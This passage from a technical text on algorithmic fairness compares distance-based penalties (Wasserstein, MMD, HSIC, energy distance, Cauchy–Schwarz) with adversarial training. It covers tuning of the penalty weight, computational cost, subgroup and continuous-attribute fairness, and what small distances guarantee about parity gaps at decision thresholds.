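where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the average square over all ranks, and $\bar Q$ and $\Delta$ are the average and gap of the new curves. On a line, Wasserstein distances compare the groups rank by rank, so the fairness limit concerns only $\Delta$. Changing the weighted average would add error and gain nothing. The problem reduces to finding the allowed gap curve closest to $\Delta^*$, and the answer depends on the distance:

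- $W_1$ limits the average absolute gap. The solution subtracts the same amount from every gap and sets the smaller ones to zero, which is called soft-thresholding.
- $W_2$ limits the root mean square gap. The solution multiplies every gap by the same factor, which is shrinkage.
- $W_\infty$ limits the largest gap. The solution cuts every gap above $\varepsilon$ down to $\varepsilon$, which is clipping.

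For example, take predicted salaries, in thousands, of 20, 30, 40 and 50 in group 0 and 20, 32, 46 and 62 in group 1. Halving each distance has quite different effects:

| Limit | Gap at lowest rank | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| $W_1$ from 5 to 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| $W_2$ from 6.8 to 3.4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| $W_\infty$ from 12 to 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

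With groups of equal size, the $W_2$ rule moves the highest salaries from 50 and 62 to 53 and 59. If group 1 were 10% of the population, changes to its members' salaries would account for nine-tenths of the reduction in the gap, because squared loss counts people equally and the same shift adds less loss when it applies to fewer people.

The formula also explains why partial parity adds relatively little error. Allowing a fraction $\tau$ of the original $W_2$ increases error by $(1-\tau)^2$ times as much as exact parity does, so halving the distance adds a quarter as much error. The simulations are consistent with this. In one with 2,000 records, halving the limit removed almost half of the gap on test data and added about a quarter as much error as exact parity did.

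The developer sorts the model's predictions within each group on a separate calibration sample and computes the adjusted curves. For each new person, the program finds their prediction's rank within their group and returns the adjusted value at that rank. Wang and colleagues tried this on income predictions for 207,019 Californian adults, divided into White and non-White. Requiring exact parity on the calibration sample reduced the distance on test data by more than 90%, while $R^2$, the share of variance that the model explains, fell by 0.0078 from 0.5817. Some distance remains because the program estimates the ranks on one sample and applies them to another.

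This is a strong alternative to a penalty on the score, and it doesn't require retraining when the limit changes. But, like an encoder that takes $S$ as an input, it needs each person's group at prediction time. It also leaves the representation unchanged. The three simple rules apply only to squared loss with two groups; other convex losses or more than two groups generally require numerical optimisation.

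### What the penalty weight does

The same formula shows how a penalty weight behaves in an idealised regression, where the model can use $S$ and fit any curve. Adding $\lambda W_1$ to the mean squared error and minimising at each rank gives soft-thresholding with a threshold of

$$\frac{\lambda}{2r_0r_1}$$

while adding $\lambda W_2^2$ multiplies every gap by $r_0r_1/(r_0r_1+\lambda)$. In the salary example with equal groups, the threshold of 4 that halved $W_1$ corresponds to $\lambda=2$. If group 1 is only 5% of the population, the same $\lambda$ gives a threshold of 21, which removes every gap completely. A weight tuned on balanced groups can therefore be far too strong for a small minority.

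As $\lambda$ increases, a $W_1$ penalty reaches exact parity at a finite weight, after which further increases change nothing, while a squared $W_2$ penalty only approaches parity. Real networks will not follow this pattern exactly, but it is a reason to expect a different useful range of $\lambda$ for each distance, and to search for that range again after changing the loss, the groups or the size of the representation.

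### Sweeping the weight

A reasonable procedure is the following.

1. Decide which fairness measure matters, such as the parity gap at a threshold of 0.5, and the largest acceptable value. Do this before seeing any results.
2. Train with $\lambda=0$ and with a grid of values, each about three times the last, from one that has no visible effect to one that makes the predictions nearly useless. Use several random seeds for each.
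3. Measure accuracy and the chosen gap on validation data, average them over the seeds, and plot one against the other.
4. Among the weights that meet the limit, take the one with the highest validation accuracy.
5. Fix that choice, then measure the model once on test data.

The plot should show the parity gap rather than the penalty logged during training, which is in different units and is computed on data the model has already fitted.

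A developer who picks the model with the smallest measured parity gap will tend to understate its true gap. Suppose 17 models all have a true gap of 0.05. With 3,000 validation records, a quarter of them from the minority, and an approval rate of about 30%, each measured gap has a standard error of about 0.02. If the errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would average 0.014, less than a third of the true value. In practice the models share the same validation records, so their errors are correlated and the understatement is smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

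Averaging over seeds reduces noise from training but not from the choice of validation records. Repeated random splits help with both. A safety margin is also useful. With a standard error of 0.02 and a limit of 0.05, the measured gap has to be at most about 0.017 before the developer can be 95% confident that a model fixed in advance meets the limit. If that is too demanding, the validation set is too small to support the claim. Checking neighbouring weights also helps, because a dip in the gap at a single value of $\lambda$ is probably noise.

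Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, use a protocol worth copying. In one experiment, they give every method exactly 17 penalty weights, fixed in advance and including zero. In a benchmark of 21 datasets with 11 seeds each, they set a tight, a middle and a loose fairness limit from validation results alone. For each method, they choose the model with the lowest validation error within each limit, and only then use the test data. If no method reaches a limit, they record it as unattainable instead of loosening it.

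The measured curve needn't be smooth or even monotone. Wang and colleagues found a shallow dip in test accuracy as they loosened the fairness limit for three groups. Deleting points that look worse than their neighbours on test data is another way of selecting on noise. Searching over several weights raises this risk further because it tries more models. Park and Lim use an evolutionary search to tune two penalty weights and the strength of their contact adjustment, and results from such a search need a fresh test set even more than results from a simple grid search do.

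### Conditioning on the true label

Demographic parity takes no account of whether applicants actually repay. Equalized odds requires predictions to have the same distribution in both groups among people who repay, and also among people who default. Equal opportunity requires this only among people who repay. The change to the penalty is simple: compute the distance separately within each label and add the results,

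$$d_{\mathcal V}(P_{0,1},P_{1,1})+d_{\mathcal V}(P_{0,0},P_{1,0})$$

where $P_{s,y}$ is the distribution in group $s$ among people with label $y$. For equal opportunity, keep only the term with $y=1$.

The batch now has to include four sets of people instead of two, one for each combination of group and label. If only 20% of a 5% minority has the label $Y=1$, the batch size must be about 660, instead of 128, to keep the chance of drawing fewer than two such people near 1%. The practical solution is to draw a fixed number from each set and reweight the prediction loss as before.

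Conditioning on a label also weakens the case for penalising the representation. If $Z$ has the same distribution in each group among people who repay their loans, every head on $Z$ satisfies equal opportunity for loan repayment. But a vendor who predicts insurance claims will want equal opportunity for claims, which the penalty did not condition on.

### Several groups and crossed attributes

With $K$ groups, the developer can penalise the distances between all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs or compare each group with the whole population. The second option takes less computation and still bounds the pairwise distances. If every group is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the population, any two groups are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, by the triangle inequality. But because the population includes the group itself, this comparison understates how much a large group differs from everyone else. For an IPM,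 the distance from a group with share $r$ to the population is exactly $1-r$ times its distance to everyone else, so for a group that makes up 75% of the data it is only a quarter of that distance.

Comparing every group only with the largest one is riskier because it can miss a large distance between two smaller groups. When Wang and colleagues divided the Californian sample into White, Black and Asian adults, about three quarters were White, but the largest distance on test data was between the Black and Asian groups at every fairness limit.

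Penalising each attribute separately can miss differences between subgroups, a problem called fairness gerrymandering. Suppose a bank approves 60% of men of race A and of women of race B, but 40% of men of race B and of women of race A. If the four subgroups are equally large, the approval rate is 50% for each sex and each race, even though the subgroups differ by 20 points. Penalising differences across all subgroups would prevent this, but $q$ binary attributes create $2^q$ subgroups, and with ten attributes most of the 1,024 may have almost no members.

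Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, therefore keep only the subgroups above a minimum size and add the groups defined by each single attribute. They compare each set of people $W$ in this collection $\mathcal W$ with everyone outside it, and take the largest distance:

$$\sup_{W\in\mathcal W} d_{\mathcal V}(P_W,P_{W^c})$$

For suitable classes of models and discriminators, the estimation error is at most of order $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal W|/n_{\mathcal W}}$, up to slowly growing factors, where $|\mathcal W|$ is the number of comparisons and $n_{\mathcal W}$ is the number of people in the smallest set in any comparison. Adding tiny subgroups therefore raises the bound much more than adding comparisons does. Going from 10 comparisons to 1,000 raises it by a factor of about 1.7, while shrinking the smallest set from 1,000 people to 10 raises it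 by a factor of 10.

They reject MMD for this task because the computation grows with the number of comparisons times $n^2$, and because a kernel is hard to choose. Their alternative trains a single discriminator on an upper bound for the whole collection, which is adversarial training again. The amount of computation is a serious problem for a full dataset but much less so for a batch. Every comparison can use the same similarity matrix, and for 100 subgroups in a batch of 1,024 the remaining sums take about 100 million multiplications, which is little work for a graphics processor. The energy distance also has no bandwidth to choose. With either approach, it is still difficult to get enough members of each subgroup in every batch.

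### Continuous attributes such as age

Age has no natural groups. Splitting people at 40 ignores differences between ages 41 and 80, and using many narrow bins leaves few people in each. The method in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, called FREM, avoids bins by comparing the representation at each age with the representation in the whole population and averaging over ages:

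$$\text{EIPM}(Z;S)=\mathbb{E}_S\big[d_{\mathcal V}(P_{Z|S},P_Z)\big]$$

EIPM stands for the expectation of IPMs. It is hard to estimate because a dataset may contain only one person with any exact value of $S$, so there is no usable sample from $P_{Z|S}$. FREM builds an approximate sample from people with similar values of $S$, such as people of similar age.

1. Pick a person $i$ in the batch and give everyone else a weight that falls with their difference in age. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 5 years, someone of the same age gets weight 1, someone 5 years older gets 0.61, and someone 10 years older gets 0.14.
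2. Divide the weights by their sum. The weighted batch now stands in for people of $i$'s age.
3. Subtract $1/(n-1)$ from each weight, where $n$ is the batch size. The result, $A_{ij}$, is positive for people close to $i$ in age and negative for the rest.
4. Compute the MMD between the weighted batch and the equally weighted batch, leaving out person $i$.
5. Repeat for every $i$, average the results, multiply by $\lambda$ and add the product to the prediction loss.

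With MMD, steps 4 and 5 have a closed form:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\Big(\sum_{j,k\neq i}A_{ij}A_{ik}\,k(Z_j,Z_k)\Big)^{1/2}$$

A closed form is essential here because a batch of 1,024 requires 1,024 distances at every training step. A metric without one, such as the sigmoid metric, would require 1,024 inner searches per step.

The published pseudo-code omits the square root, so it computes an average of squared distances. It also builds an array with $n^3$ entries, which takes about 4.3 gigabytes for a batch of 1,024. To get the same inner sums with only $n^2$ entries in memory, one can set the diagonal of $A$ to zero, multiply $A$ by the similarity matrix, multiply the result entry by entry with $A$, and sum each row.

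Because FREM smooths over age and not over $Z$, the theoretical rate at which its error shrinks does not depend on the size of the representation. The error still depends heavily on the bandwidth for age. In simulations with 100 records and a one-dimensional representation, the best bandwidth gave typical errors of 0.018 to 0.027 in three settings, compared with 0.034 to 0.040 for the best number of bins. But the smallest bandwidth tested did worse in all three settings than splitting the data into two bins. FREM chooses the bandwidth on validation data, and a developer should treat that choice as part of the search.

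The average also dilutes differences that affect few people. For a binary attribute, EIPM equals $2r_0r_1$ times the distance between the groups. This is half the distance when the groups are equal in size, but less than a tenth of it when one group makes up 5% of the population. Similarly, a model may treat people over 80 very differently without raising the average much, so the developer should also check the distances for individual ages.

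The sensitive attribute was age in the Adult and Pokec experiments. On the Crime data, where the task was to predict a community's crime rate, it was the Black share of the community's population. The table gives the Crime results, and lower is better in every column. Maximal correlation is the largest correlation between any function of the prediction and any function of the attribute, and mutual information is another measure of their dependence.

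| Method | Mean absolute error | Maximal correlation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.096 | 0.569 | 0.346 |
| Adversary that predicts the attribute | 0.149 | 0.384 | 0.226 |
| Penalty on average predictions | 0.164 | 0.128 | 0.078 |
| Maximal-correlation penalty on predictions | 0.153 | 0.115 | 0.050 |
| MMD with two groups, split at the mean | 0.149 | 0.128 | 0.053 |
| FREM | 0.149 | 0.104 | 0.022 |

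FREM has the lowest dependence on both measures, at the same error as the adversary. But the ordinary MMD penalty with two groups comes fairly close on maximal correlation, and the test sets were again small. The case for smoothing is clearer on Adult, where methods that split age into two groups could not reduce the dependence of average predictions on age below a certain level. Adding bins to the MMD penalty stopped helping after 10 bins on Adult and 3 on Crime, and FREM still did better. FREM also outperformed its baselines on Adult when the requirement was equal opportunity, which uses only the records with $Y=1$.

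FREM handles one continuous attribute. With several attributes, hardly anyone in a batch is close to anyone else on all of them. Petrulionyte and colleagues instead train a second network to predict the model's output from the attributes, and penalise the variance of that network's predictions. This method handles ten attributes at once, but it brings back the need to fit an inner model at every training step, and it equalises only average predictions.

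The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) also provides a closed-form penalty. It is the squared MMD between the joint distribution of predictions and attributes and the joint distribution they would have if independent. It needs one kernel for the predictions and one for the attributes, but no bins. On the Crime data with ten demographic attributes, an HSIC penalty and the two versions of Petrulionyte and colleagues' method had the lowest errors over most of the range of disparities. In their controlled test, the HSIC baseline could detect only linear association and missed a nonlinear dependence that their method detected. A developer who uses HSIC should therefore choose characteristic kernels for both the predictions and the attributes.

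## What is saved compared with adversarial training

Closed-form penalties can take less computing time than adversarial training, but the saving depends mainly on the batch size, and MMD on a large batch may save none. The reduction in tuning often matters more. Closed-form penalties also have a reputation for being more stable.

### The work in one training step

If a batch has 512 people, the representation has 60 coordinates, and the adversary has one hidden layer of 100 units, a forward pass through the adversary takes about 3.1 million multiplications (512 × 60 × 100), ignoring the small output layer. Each update of the adversary requires this forward pass and a backward pass of the same size. Computing the encoder's gradient takes one more pass in each direction through the adversary. With five adversary updates per step, a common choice, the total is about 37 million multiplications.

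A squared MMD penalty on the same batch needs 512², or 262,144, kernel values. Each value depends on the distance between two 60-coordinate vectors, so the distances take about 16 million multiplications and their gradient takes about as many again. The total of 31 million is only slightly less than for the adversary.

With $b$ people in the batch, $d$ coordinates, $h$ hidden units and $k$ adversary updates per step, the two counts are roughly

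$$\text{adversary: } 2(k+1)\,b\,d\,h \qquad\qquad \text{MMD: } 2\,b^2 d$$

The two counts are equal when $b=(k+1)h$. MMD therefore needs fewer multiplications only for batches of fewer than 600 people with five updates, or fewer than 200 with the single update that Madras and colleagues use. The table gives the counts in millions of multiplications.

| Method | Batch of 128 | Batch of 512 | Batch of 2,048 |
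|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary, five updates | 9.2 | 37 | 147 |
| Adversary, one update | 3.1 | 12 | 49 |
| Sigmoid metric, two updates | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Squared MMD or energy distance | 2.0 | 31 | 503 |

Although the sigmoid metric has no closed form, it needs by far the least arithmetic because its discriminator is a single unit.

A closed form saves far more computation when the penalty applies to single scores. Sorting 512 scores for $W_1$ takes about 4,600 comparisons. An adversary with 100 hidden units takes more than a million multiplications over five updates, even if its only input is the score.

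These counts may understate MMD's advantage on a graphics processor, which can compare all the pairs at once but has to run the adversary's updates one after another.

The difference in training time also depends on the size of the encoder. If the encoder takes a million multiplications per person, a training step on 512 people takes about 1.5 billion, and either MMD or the five-update adversary adds only 2% to 2.5%. The choice of penalty makes little difference to training time in that case, unless the developer draws a fresh batch for every adversary update and reruns the encoder each time. The penalty's computation matters most for small models on tabular data, but those usually train in seconds or minutes.

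### Settings to tune

Every method needs a penalty weight. Rychener and colleagues warn that the results can be highly sensitive to it, even with their closed-form penalty.

An adversary adds at least five more choices: its depth, width, loss, learning rate, and number of updates per step. The sigmoid metric fixes the architecture but still requires a learning rate and a number of updates. MMD requires a kernel and a bandwidth. $W_1$ on scores and the energy distance require only the penalty weight, except that the energy distance also requires a control on scale when it applies to a representation.

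These choices multiply the number of training runs. If a developer tries 17 penalty weights, using $W_1$ or the energy distance takes 17 runs per random seed. Trying three bandwidths for MMD takes 51 runs, and trying every combination of three widths, three learning rates and three update counts for an adversary takes 459.

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments for *FFB*, a benchmark of fairness methods, using 14,428 hours of GPU time, or an average of 19 minutes per experiment. At that rate, 17 runs take over five hours and 459 runs take about six days. Few developers would search the full grid, but those who don't risk comparing a well-tuned penalty with a poorly tuned adversary.

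### Measured training times

Rychener and colleagues timed their energy-distance penalty on four classification datasets, training a network with 16 hidden units on a desktop computer. They compared it with the Sinkhorn penalty of Oneto, Donini and colleagues, and with a method by Cho and colleagues that estimates the distribution of scores with a kernel. The table gives average training times in seconds.

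| Dataset | Energy distance | Kernel density baseline | Sinkhorn penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 6.66 | 10.54 | 416.18 |
| Communities and Crime | 8.39 | 13.52 | 217.27 |
| COMPAS | 9.99 | 17.33 | 2,299.37 |
| Adult | 149.61 | 141.35 | Ran out of memory |

The energy distance was 62 times as fast as the Sinkhorn penalty on Drug and 230 times as fast on COMPAS, with a similar trade-off between accuracy and fairness. But none of these methods is adversarial, and all penalise the model's outputs, so the table can't show that a closed-form penalty on a representation trains faster than an adversary.

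It isn't a clean test of the Sinkhorn algorithm either. Rychener and colleagues found no public code for that baseline, so they wrote their own version, which processed the whole training set at every step. On the Drug dataset, it made 500 updates with all 1,413 training records, while the energy-distance method made about 5,500 updates with batches of 128. Each Sinkhorn step therefore compared over 120 times as many pairs.

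The nearly equal total training times on Adult, by contrast, understate the energy-distance method's speed per pass. It took 0.30 seconds per pass through the data, while the kernel density baseline took 0.71. The totals were close because the energy-distance method made 500 passes, in batches of 2,048, and the baseline made only 200, in batches of 512.

A second set of timings used a penalty for equal opportunity, which covers only people with a positive label. They make up about a quarter of Adult, so about one sixteenth of the pairs remained. With the same training settings, the time on Adult fell from 149.61 seconds to 29.93. Comparing pairs must therefore have taken most of the original training time, and computing the energy distance by sorting would have avoided most of that work.

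For linear models, an older convex method by Zafar and colleagues was faster than the energy distance on Drug, COMPAS and Adult. On Drug, it took 0.35 seconds, compared with 5.89 for the energy distance. The energy distance had the better trade-off on every dataset except COMPAS.

Kim and colleagues timed the sigmoid metric against the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues. Averaged over five runs, the adversarial method took 17% longer on Adult, 21% longer on COMPAS and 18% longer on Health. Kim and colleagues describe this as a saving of about 20%, but the sigmoid metric took 15% to 17% less time than the adversarial method.

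That saving is small given how little arithmetic a single unit needs. Most of the training time probably went on the encoder, the head or decoder, and the fixed overhead of each step. A closed-form penalty would also remove the two discriminator updates that the sigmoid metric needs, so it might save somewhat more on small batches. Neither paper tested this directly, so the case for faster training with MMD or the energy distance rests more on counting operations than on measured times.

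### Stability

A closed-form penalty depends only on the model and the batch, whereas an adversarial penalty also depends on the adversary's training so far, which adds another source of variation between runs.

Kim and colleagues tested stability on the Adult dataset by training with two optimisers and two learning rates. With Adam, the adversarial baseline's trade-off between accuracy and parity changed considerably with the learning rate, while the sigmoid metric's stayed much the same. When they varied the penalty weight, the sigmoid metric's results changed smoothly, but many of the adversary's runs ended in poor solutions. In a separate test, the sigmoid metric was less sensitive to the number of coordinates in the representation.

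Computing the sigmoid metric still requires searching for a maximum, so these experiments are evidence for using a smaller discriminator rather than removing it. A closed form does not guarantee stable training either, since the variational fair autoencoder's results were less stable.

The benchmark by Han and colleagues is more independent, because they were not proposing their own method. They compared two adversarial methods with three penalties on predictions: the difference of means, mutual information, and HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence described earlier. They ran 27,568 experiments on the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and scaled each result by an ordinary model's result on the same dataset.

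One adversarial method, whose adversary predicts the group from the model's predictions, gave scattered results with no consistent trade-off. Raising its penalty weight did not reliably reduce unfairness, whereas it generally did for the other methods. But the method of Madras and colleagues, whose adversary takes the representation as input, had the most stable fairness during training of all the methods. Adversarial training is therefore not always unstable, and the adversary's design seems to matter a great deal.

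Han and colleagues trained both adversaries with gradient reversal, which they chose for its stability. It updates the adversary and the encoder in a single backward pass, reversing the sign of the gradient before it reaches the encoder. In our example with 512 people, this takes about 9 million multiplications, less than a third as many as MMD. The usual alternating updates might have been slower and less stable.

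For most methods, fairness fluctuated more than accuracy during training on tabular and image data. Han and colleagues got stable fairness results by reducing the learning rate in stages and stopping training once the rate fell below 0.00001. A developer who stops at an arbitrary point may get a parity gap that is small or large by chance, whether or not the method uses an adversary.

### Comparisons between penalties

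HSIC had the best overall trade-off in the benchmark. It did particularly well on tabular data and less well on images. Han and colleagues did not list MMD among their methods, but with a binary sensitive attribute HSIC is a rescaled MMD. If $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the groups' shares of the data, then

$$\text{HSIC}=c\,r_0^2r_1^2\,\text{MMD}^2(P_0,P_1)$$

where $c$ depends only on the kernel for the attribute. To see why, note that HSIC is the squared size of the covariance between the kernel features of the prediction and those of the attribute. When the attribute has two values, this covariance is $r_0r_1$ times the difference between the groups' mean embeddings, combined with a fixed difference between the attribute's two features. The benchmark's HSIC result is therefore good evidence for an MMD penalty on scores. It doesn't tell us how MMD on a representation would compare with an adversary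 on the same layer.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, found weaker results for MMD. They proposed a penalty built from the same three average similarities as MMD. Write $A_0$ and $A_1$ for the average similarity within each group and $B$ for the average between them. Then

$$\text{MMD}^2=A_0+A_1-2B,\qquad D_{CS}=\log A_0+\log A_1-2\log B$$

MMD is the distance between the groups' mean embeddings, while the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence, $D_{CS}$, depends only on the angle between those embeddings. For the eight applicants, with a bandwidth of 0.2, the squared MMD is 0.034 and the divergence is 0.067. Both use every pair in the batch, so they take about the same time to compute.

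Liu and colleagues compared the penalties on five datasets, two of them from the American Community Survey (ACS). Each dataset had two sensitive attributes, and the results are averages over ten splits. The table gives the parity gap in percentage points.

| Dataset and attribute | No penalty | Difference of means | MMD | HSIC | Cauchy–Schwarz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 16.52 | 1.29 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.42 |
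| Adult, race | 13.47 | 2.45 | 2.58 | 7.90 | 2.16 |
| COMPAS, gender | 13.22 | 5.78 | 3.09 | 1.84 | 1.30 |
| COMPAS, race | 17.24 | 8.70 | 4.42 | 2.21 | 1.79 |
| ACS income, gender | 10.26 | 0.96 | 2.45 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| ACS income, race | 10.06 | 0.56 | 1.45 | 1.04 | 0.81 |
| ACS travel time, gender | 8.32 | 0.29 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| ACS travel time, race | 9.28 | 0.82 | 3.97 | 1.75 | 0.55 |
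| CelebA faces, gender | 51.66 | 0.46 | 1.39 | 2.24 | 0.98 |
| CelebA faces, age | 41.74 | 2.43 | 3.49 | 1.99 | 1.28 |

MMD left a larger gap than the simple difference of means in eight of the ten rows, all except the two for COMPAS. In six of those eight, it also had lower accuracy. Some of the differences in the gap are negligible, such as 2.58 against 2.45 for race on Adult, where the standard deviations are about 0.7. Others are large, such as 3.97 against 0.82 for race in the travel-time data.

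MMD does poorly here, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distance, because Liu and colleagues define their MMD penalty on the representation and the other penalties on the predictions. A representation penalty also acts on group differences that the head may never use, while the difference of means acts directly on the scores that determine the parity gap. A developer who only needs a small gap in one model's decisions should therefore try the difference-of-means penalty on scores first. It can still leave other differences between the groups, and on COMPAS it left nearly twice the gap that MMD did.

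Placement and tuning may also explain why MMD and HSIC gave such different results, since for these binary attributes they measure the same thing up to scale. On Adult, the smaller group makes up about 32% of the data for gender but only 10% for race. The factor $r_0^2r_1^2$ is therefore about a sixth as large for race, and so is the effect of the same HSIC weight. HSIC left a gap of 7.90 points for race and had slightly higher accuracy than the model with no penalty, as we would expect if the weight was too low.

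The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty had a smaller gap than MMD in every row. Liu and colleagues attribute its advantage partly to a "tighter bound", but they prove only that, for normal distributions, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A smaller penalty value does not by itself give a stronger guarantee of fairness. The experimental results are better evidence, although they come from the researchers who designed the penalty, and none of the listed baselines uses an adversary.

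Comparing numbers across papers is even less reliable. Han and colleagues found that the accuracy reported for Adult varied by 17 percentage points across five earlier papers, which prepared and split the data differently. They also found that some popular datasets are poor tests of a fairness method. An ordinary model's parity gap for race averaged only 1.35 points on the KDD census data, with a standard deviation of 1.17, so almost any penalty will appear to work on such a dataset.

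## What a small penalty guarantees about decisions

Experiments measure parity gaps only for the heads and data tested. A developer who gives an encoder to a vendor also wants to know how unfair heads trained later could be. A small IPM limits the unfairness of some of those heads, and the discriminator class determines which ones.

### The basic inequality

Take a head $f$ and, as before, a function $\phi$ that determines whether we measure the parity gap or the mean score gap. If the combined function $\phi\circ f$ belongs to the discriminator class $\mathcal V$, then

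$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi(f(Z))]-\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[\phi(f(Z))]\,\big|\;\le\;\sup_{v\in\mathcal V}\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[v(Z)]-\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[v(Z)]\,\big|=d_{\mathcal V}(P_0,P_1)$$

The inequality holds because the left-hand side is the difference in averages for one member of the class, and the IPM is the largest such difference over all members. Kim and colleagues regard this direct link to fairness as the obvious advantage of IPMs over other measures.

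Many heads don't belong to the class exactly, so we need a slightly more general version. Multiplying a function by $c$ multiplies its gap by $c$, and adding a constant leaves the gap unchanged. Replacing a function with another that is never more than $e$ away from it changes each group's average by at most $e$. So if $c\,v$ plus a constant stays within $e$ of $\phi\circ f$ everywhere, for some $v$ in the class, then

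$$\text{gap}\;\le\;c\,d_{\mathcal V}(P_0,P_1)+2e$$

The guarantee is useful only when $c$ and $e$ can both be small.

### Which heads each distance covers

Total variation takes the maximum over all functions with values between 0 and 1, so it covers every head that outputs a decision or a probability, at every threshold. If the total variation is 0.05, no such head has a parity gap above 0.05. Madras and colleagues get the same bound from an optimal adversary. *Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) defines a representation's fairness by total variation to get guarantees for tasks the data owner doesn't know about.

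The mutual information between $Z$ and $S$ also bounds the parity gap of every head. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) builds on a result of Gupta and colleagues that some increasing function of the gap never exceeds this mutual information. If the groups are equal in size and we measure information in nats, half the squared gap is one such function. A mutual information of 0.01 nats then limits the gap to 0.14.

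Total variation is hard to measure because the value computed from raw samples of a continuous representation is always at or near 1. Shen and colleagues train with an MMD penalty instead. But the guarantee depends on total variation, and a small MMD does not imply a small total variation, as the two normal distributions in twenty dimensions showed.

The guarantee also covers only demographic parity. Shen and colleagues warn that predictions from a perfectly fair representation can still be maximally unfair by other definitions. Suppose $Z$ is a coin flip in both groups, but only people with heads repay their loans in group 1, and only people with tails repay in group 0. A bank that lends to everyone with heads has a parity gap of zero, yet it lends to every reliable borrower in group 1 and to none in group 0. Shen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when $Z$ also predicts the label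 well. Their result doesn't rule out the example because, with groups of equal size, $Z$ alone doesn't help predict repayment.

The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between the groups' representations limits the mean score gap for any head whose output changes gradually. A head with slope at most $L$ is $L$ times a function with slope at most 1, so its mean score gap is at most $L\,W_1$. A logistic head passes a weighted sum $w\cdot z+b$ through a sigmoid, and its slope is at most a quarter of the length of $w$. If $w$ has length 20 and $W_1$ is 0.02, the mean score gap is at most $5\times0.02=0.1$.

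But the developer doesn't control the slope of a vendor's classifier head. If the vendor's weights have length 400, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because a gap between average probabilities can't exceed 1.

For MMD, the corresponding quantity is the head's norm $B$ in the kernel's function space, and the mean score gap is at most $B\cdot\text{MMD}$. A support vector machine that uses the same kernel has the score $\sum_i\alpha_i k(z_i,z)$ plus a constant, and we can compute the norm from the fitted model:

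$$B=\Big(\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(z_i,z_j)\Big)^{1/2}$$

The MMD between the two groups' scores, across the eight applicants, was 0.18 at a bandwidth of 0.2. A support vector machine with a norm of 3 on those scores could therefore have a gap of up to 0.55 between the groups' average outputs. The MMD usually gives no such bound for a neural network or a decision tree, because functions with kinks or jumps lie outside the Gaussian kernel's space.

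*FairSplit* (2026) proves a related bound on the distance between groups' average logits, the scores before conversion to probabilities. It holds for linear heads and any number of groups, and depends on HSIC and on the number of coordinates in the part of the representation that the head uses. Unusually for results of this kind, a developer can compute every term after training, but the bound applies to average logits rather than decisions.

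### Why thresholds break the guarantee

Suppose everyone in group 0 scores 0.49 and everyone in group 1 scores 0.51. The Wasserstein distance between the two groups' score distributions is 0.02. A bank that approves scores of 0.5 or above lends to everybody in group 1 and nobody in group 0, so the parity gap is 1.

Other smooth distances, such as the energy distance (0.04) and the MMD at a bandwidth of 0.2 (0.10), do no better. The general inequality doesn't help either, because a threshold rule jumps from 0 to 1 and any continuous function must differ from it by at least 0.5 on one side of the jump. The error term $2e$ is therefore at least 1, however small the distance.

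Smooth substitutes for the parity gap have the same weakness. A popular one for a threshold at zero is $\phi(t)=\max(t+1,0)$, which Kim and colleagues list among the functions that $W_1$ covers. If we subtract 0.5 from every score to put the threshold at zero, its gap between the two groups is only 0.02.

*Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) introduces the term strong demographic parity for the requirement that decisions be independent of the group at every threshold. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) measures how far a model is from this requirement with the Wasserstein, total variation and Kolmogorov distances. A small total variation or Kolmogorov distance limits the gap between groups at each threshold, but a small Wasserstein distance limits only the average gap across thresholds.

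For scores between 0 and 1, $W_1$ is the average gap across thresholds, so the share of thresholds with a gap of $g$ or more is at most $W_1/g$. With a $W_1$ of 0.02, at most 10% of thresholds can have a gap of 0.2 or more. This would be reassuring if the bank picked its threshold without looking at the scores, but it will often choose one near the scores of many applicants, where a small shift in scores changes many decisions.

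### A bound for scores that are spread out

The counterexample depends on a whole group having the same score. If the scores are spread out, $W_1$ does limit the parity gap. To show this, suppose group 0's scores have a density of at most $M$, so that an interval of width $x$ contains at most a fraction $Mx$ of the group.

1. Let the parity gap at some threshold be $\delta$. Move the threshold down if group 1 has the higher approval rate, and up if it has the lower one. Group 1's rate then either stays put or moves further away from group 0's.
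2. Group 0's rate changes by at most $Mx$ when the threshold moves by $x$. The gap is therefore still at least $\delta-Mx$, and closing it takes a move of at least $\delta/M$.
3. Plotted against the threshold, the gap covers at least a triangle of height $\delta$ and base $\delta/M$. $W_1$ is the total area under that plot, so it is at least $\delta^2/2M$.

Rearranging gives

$$\delta\;\le\;\sqrt{2M\,W_1}$$

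With $M=2$ and $W_1=0.01$, the parity gap is at most 0.2 at every threshold. *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics* (2022) studies such bounds in general. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) gives the special case where one distribution is a standard normal, whose density is at most 0.40.

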